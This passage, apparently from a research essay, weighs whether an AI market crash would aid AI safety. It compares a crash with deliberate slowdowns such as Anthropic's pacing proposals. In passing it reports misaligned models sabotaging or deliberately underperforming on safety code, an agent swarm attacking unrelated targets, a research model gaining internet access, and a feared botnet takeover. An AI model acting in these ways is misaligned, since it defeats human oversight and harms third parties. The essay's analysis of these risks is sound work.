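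I think Armstrong's first step is too quick, or at least it doesn't follow from his own account of bubbles. He accepts that LLMs could transform the economy while the companies that make them fail to profit, because cheap open models are at most about a year behind. A bubble could burst for that reason alone, leaving LLMs as likely to lead to AGI as before and research on aligning them just as valuable.

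Even if AGI comes from something else, much of the current work might carry over. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* describes two ways this could happen. Researchers could reuse some of their methods directly, such as tests of how a model behaves, or they could use well-aligned LLMs to help train and supervise the new kind of AI. Methods that depend on how LLMs work would be harder to reuse. For example, some researchers look for bad intentions in the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which wouldn't work on an AI that doesn't reason in words.

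### How long does alignment need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that a few more years under a moratorium on large training runs would not solve alignment. He hoped people would use the time to make humans more intelligent, though he doubted there would be enough of it to do so through genetic engineering. He also expected AI to keep improving under a fixed limit on compute, only more slowly, because algorithms would still get better. If he is right, a two-year bust would achieve very little by itself.

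*How hard a problem is alignment* is more hopeful. It compares problems by how many person-years they took, and suggests that alignment is harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo program. On this view, even a short delay is useful if there are people to do the work. A field of 2,000 researchers gains 2,000 person-years from a one-year delay, but loses the same number if a two-year bust halves its staff.

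### When AI does the safety research

Counting people may soon be the wrong way to measure alignment research, because AI is taking over some of the work. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, AI mostly helps alignment researchers with code and mathematics, and that help is growing fast. The essay also warns that misaligned models have been shown to sabotage this kind of coding or deliberately do it badly, so people still need to check the results closely.

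If AI does more of the work in safety research, the field will need the same models and chips that a bust would make scarcer. The damage might be limited at first, because existing models would remain after a crash, chips might be cheaper to rent, and experiments on small models don't need much compute. Safety researchers would lose the better models that companies would otherwise have built, but so would the people trying to build AGI.

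Safety experiments on the largest models would suffer more, because they need a lot of compute, much of which belongs to AI companies. A company with less compute would have to divide it between safety experiments and its next product, and investors who had just lost money would probably push for the product.

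## Would a crash help to restrict AI, and how does it compare with a deliberate slowdown?

Even if a crash bought little time for research, it might make AI easier to regulate, which was Remmelt's main reason for wanting one. A law could keep restraining companies long after investors returned. For this to work, the companies would have to lose political influence while enough people still wanted to restrict them.

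### Would weaker companies mean stronger laws?

Remmelt told one critic that several of the groups he hoped to unite, including artists and environmentalists, were already outraged about AI, as were privacy advocates and some Christians. He thought a crash would bring out this anger, along with wider frustrations about tech billionaires in government and the lack of stable jobs.

Most of these groups don't need to believe in AGI to support restrictions on AI. Artists want to be paid for training data whether or not the models will ever be dangerous, so rules on data and liability could survive even if people stopped believing that AGI is coming. Limits on compute are harder to justify without that belief, although environmentalists might support them to save electricity. In 2024 Remmelt also suggested premarket approval, under which companies would design each model for stated uses and independent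 auditors would check its safety tests before release. That would directly restrict general-purpose models, but companies would fight it much harder than a rule about deepfakes.

Knight Lee doubted that the companies would fall so far. Lee argued that they would probably fail at different times and that someone would buy them. People would keep using AI and see the most popular brand as the winner. Only investors would be outraged, Lee thought, and they are used to losing bets. Remmelt agreed that Microsoft might take over a failing OpenAI, but he expected one big failure to spread because the whole industry relies on stories about future returns. He also thought a recession would push paying users towards cheaper products. Lee partly agreed and put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. So far, Lee looks closer to the truth about use, since the AI companies' revenue has grown far beyond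 the levels in Remmelt's lost bet. Customers who rely on AI at work would oppose strict limits even if investors had given up.

Seth Herd complained that Remmelt had no plan, and Remmelt's reply makes the complaint more serious. He said the organizers he was working with had needed years to build their last coalition and would need years again. But the opportunity he hopes a crash will create would be brief, and it may pass before anyone can use it if the coalition doesn't exist before the crash.

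A crash could also give companies more reason to lobby. Remmelt himself noted that the Pentagon might prop up AI companies as strategic assets, and some people in the industry have already raised the idea of a bailout. A government could attach conditions to a rescue, but it would then have a stake in the industry's recovery.

### The risk of looking like alarmists

Todd expected a crash to hurt safety advocates' credibility. People might brand them as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and new policies could become harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. He didn't think this reaction would be rational. The AI researcher Leo Gao expects people to switch from treating AGI as inevitable to treating it as impossible, and thinks many will find the new consensus hard to resist. Gao adds that anyone who predicted AGI soon would look worse after a burst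 bubble than if they had only been wrong about the date.

Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Obsolete reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, described their posts as "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse. Others worried about the European Union's AI Act and California's new safety law, SB 53.

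The episode shows how quickly opponents of regulation can use one weak product against people who warn about future ones, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. Both officials had worked as tech investors and already favored fast development, and California enacted SB 53 the month after GPT-5 came out. There was also no crash, and investment kept growing, so the companies never became weak in the way Remmelt's argument requires. A real crash might damage advocates' credibility more, because it would last longer and cost people money, but it would also damage the credibility of AI executives.

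Advocates who have always argued that AI safety matters even if AGI is decades away would have less to retract after a crash than those who named a year for its arrival. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said AGI would be a huge deal even if it might take 30 years.

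Events in 2026 don't fit well with the theory that AI is easier to restrict when the industry is weak. On September 14, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fears of AI taking over were a hoax, according to The Paper's *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (2026). But by late November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed both. These steps came after months of rapid progress and several alarming incidents, while AI companies were still raising enormous sums. Two episodes can't settle the matter, but in both, officials took the risk more seriously when AI looked powerful than when it looked disappointing.

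### Writing the laws before the crash

Some policy scholars also see a crash as an opening for reform, for reasons that have little to do with AGI. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, urges Congress to start debating its response now. Ramzanali describes two possible crashes. In the milder one, the technology industry takes most of the damage, as it did after the dot-com bubble. In the other, losses spread through the financial system, as they did in 2008.

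He fears the second partly because of the industry's size. The seven big technology companies that rely on the AI boom made up 35% of the US stock market, and AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He also fears it because of how companies pay for data centers. Meta, for example, arranged for a separate entity to borrow the money for a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, which kept the debt off Meta's books. Entities like this hold at least $120 billion of technology companies' debt. Much of the money comes from pension funds and insurers, so losses could reach people who have never bought a technology share.

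Chipmakers and cloud companies also own stakes in the AI companies that buy from them. If OpenAI got into trouble and cut its spending, its suppliers would lose sales and their stakes in OpenAI would lose value. Ramzanali thinks this could spread one company's problems through the whole industry.

The comparison with 2008 is plausible but uncertain. Gao, too, thinks financial institutions may become insolvent if their AI investments turn out to be worth much less than expected. One reply predicted something closer to 2000, with steep losses in AI shares but no wave of bank failures. Which is more likely depends on how much the lenders have borrowed, and the deals are so opaque that outsiders can't easily tell. Some of Ramzanali's figures are also out of date. In March he reported that Anthropic expected no profit before 2029, but Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that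 by September it had made a profit for two quarters in a row.

Ramzanali's main lesson comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress wrote quickly and with little debate after the 2008 crisis. Some assessments find that it made finance safer, but the largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis, and in 2023 the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank even though it wasn't on the official list of institutions whose failure would threaten the system. This history partly supports Remmelt, because a crash did lead to a major law regulating a powerful industry. But that law addressed the causes of the crash, so after an AI crash Congress would probably start with debt and fraud, and might never address dangerous models.

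Ramzanali's proposals fit that pattern, judging by the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. He would restrict the financing deals, prosecute fraud, expand unemployment insurance and create an agency to regulate digital markets. He would also make companies choose between developing AI and owning the data centers and chips it runs on, a rule modeled on the Glass–Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks.

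The new agency could be useful to safety advocates, but other parts of Ramzanali's plan would work against anyone hoping for a delay. He wants publicly funded research centers to buy bankrupt data centers and rent out their computing power, and he wants the government to pay for AI research that companies abandon. Both measures would keep chips and researchers working when a bust might otherwise have idled them. If his plan is the one under consideration when a crash comes, the crash could lead to a public AI program instead of a pause.

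### What the public would lose

A crash large enough to weaken AI companies would hurt many people who have nothing to do with them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned stocks. In another survey, about 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a collapse on the scale of the dot-com crash would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion held by foreign investors.

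Many people would also lose their jobs if a recession followed. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already be in a recession if it weren't for AI spending, though it didn't estimate the probability of one after a crash. The dot-com crash eliminated 200,000 jobs in Silicon Valley, and a wider recession began in March 2001. The 2008 crisis was far worse. Ramzanali counts nearly 9 million lost jobs and 10 million lost homes.

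The advocates who discuss a crash hardly mention any of this. Remmelt counts public anger over wasted money as an opportunity, and his forecast includes a recession mainly as something that could set off the crash. Todd warned about the effects on safety groups and their morale. Gao thinks a burst bubble would probably cause a recession, but mentions this as a reason to invest more cautiously. None of them weighs the public's losses against the benefits they expect. Ron Hetrick, a labor economist, comes closest. He told the Bulletin that a quick end to the boom would be "a wonderful thing" for society. His reason is that AI has starved other industries of investment, not that AI is dangerous.

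Advocates could defend leaving a recession's harm out of their argument. If a crash lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save on average 80 million of the world's eight billion people, which would outweigh almost any recession. But this defense depends on a crash lowering the risk, which is much less certain than the recession. A crash might instead cut safety funding, discredit the people giving warnings and leave cheap chips behind.

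### Slowing down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown can avoid most of this damage. A company can stop its most dangerous work, keep its safety researchers busy and resume once it has fixed a problem. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training resumed without live internet access. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

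A crash would stop the companies that ran out of money, however careful they were, so a cautious startup might close while a reckless company with a rich owner carried on. Some countries would also suffer less than others. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to an AI bubble because it focuses more on using AI in manufacturing and public services than on building the most advanced models. A crash could therefore shrink the American lead, making it harder to persuade American companies to slow down later.

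The best-known proposal for a deliberate slowdown now comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

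Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but only because researchers now have something to study. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, since researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of that time. If he is right, a year's delay would be more useful now than it would have been in 2023, and most useful to researchers who have access to the newest models.

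In Part 2, published on November 30, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this waiting period. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

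The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens. Waiting periods do more, because they slow the process by which AI improves AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The two superintelligence rows below come from that paper, and the other rows come from Lifland.

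| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 months |
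| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is automating AI research. Even then, the delays are much shorter than the year or more that the AI Futures Model gives for a lasting freeze in compute growth. A severe bust could easily delay AI more than any voluntary step companies have taken. A deliberate slowdown has the advantage of control, but companies have so far used that control sparingly.

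Many safety advocates therefore want much more than Amodei offers. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is to slow only to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposed laws but objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence itself, still encourages its rivals to do the same.

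### How investors took it

AI shares had a mixed day on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's call. The Nasdaq fell 0.56% and the S&P 500 fell 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell much further, with Nvidia down 3.36% and the main index of chip companies down 5.86%, as iNews24 reported in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributed the split to investors separating companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. Rising oil prices and bond yields also pushed the market down, so the slowdown call can't explain all of the losses.

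One strategist told Securities Times, in *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数* (2026), that an agreement among three chief executives wouldn't really change spending on chips and power, and that slower releases might help companies make money from what they had already built. The market was therefore reacting to a mild, voluntary slowdown, and a binding limit on compute could hit chipmakers far harder. Someone who wants a strict pause might have to accept some of the economic damage a crash would cause, though a government could phase the limit in.

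Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its own delay on November 30, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). That fits the suspicion that slowdown talk is good for business. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting on falling prices, had made that charge in a September 14 post, summarized by The Paper. He argued that large language models will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down. In his view, a slowdown protects the leading companies from rivals that are catching up, talk of dangerous power is hype for stock market listings, and the discussion provides cover for growth that is slowing anyway.

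Burry's first point looks weak after a year in which AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. His point about incumbents is stronger. Karpf, who takes the risks of a commercial race seriously, also asks why the company winning that race should set its pace. A slowdown could save Anthropic money on compute, as some observers told Axios. But Anthropic had signed $517 billion of compute deals in the preceding 11 months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was either covering for a collapse in demand or preparing to slow down very much.
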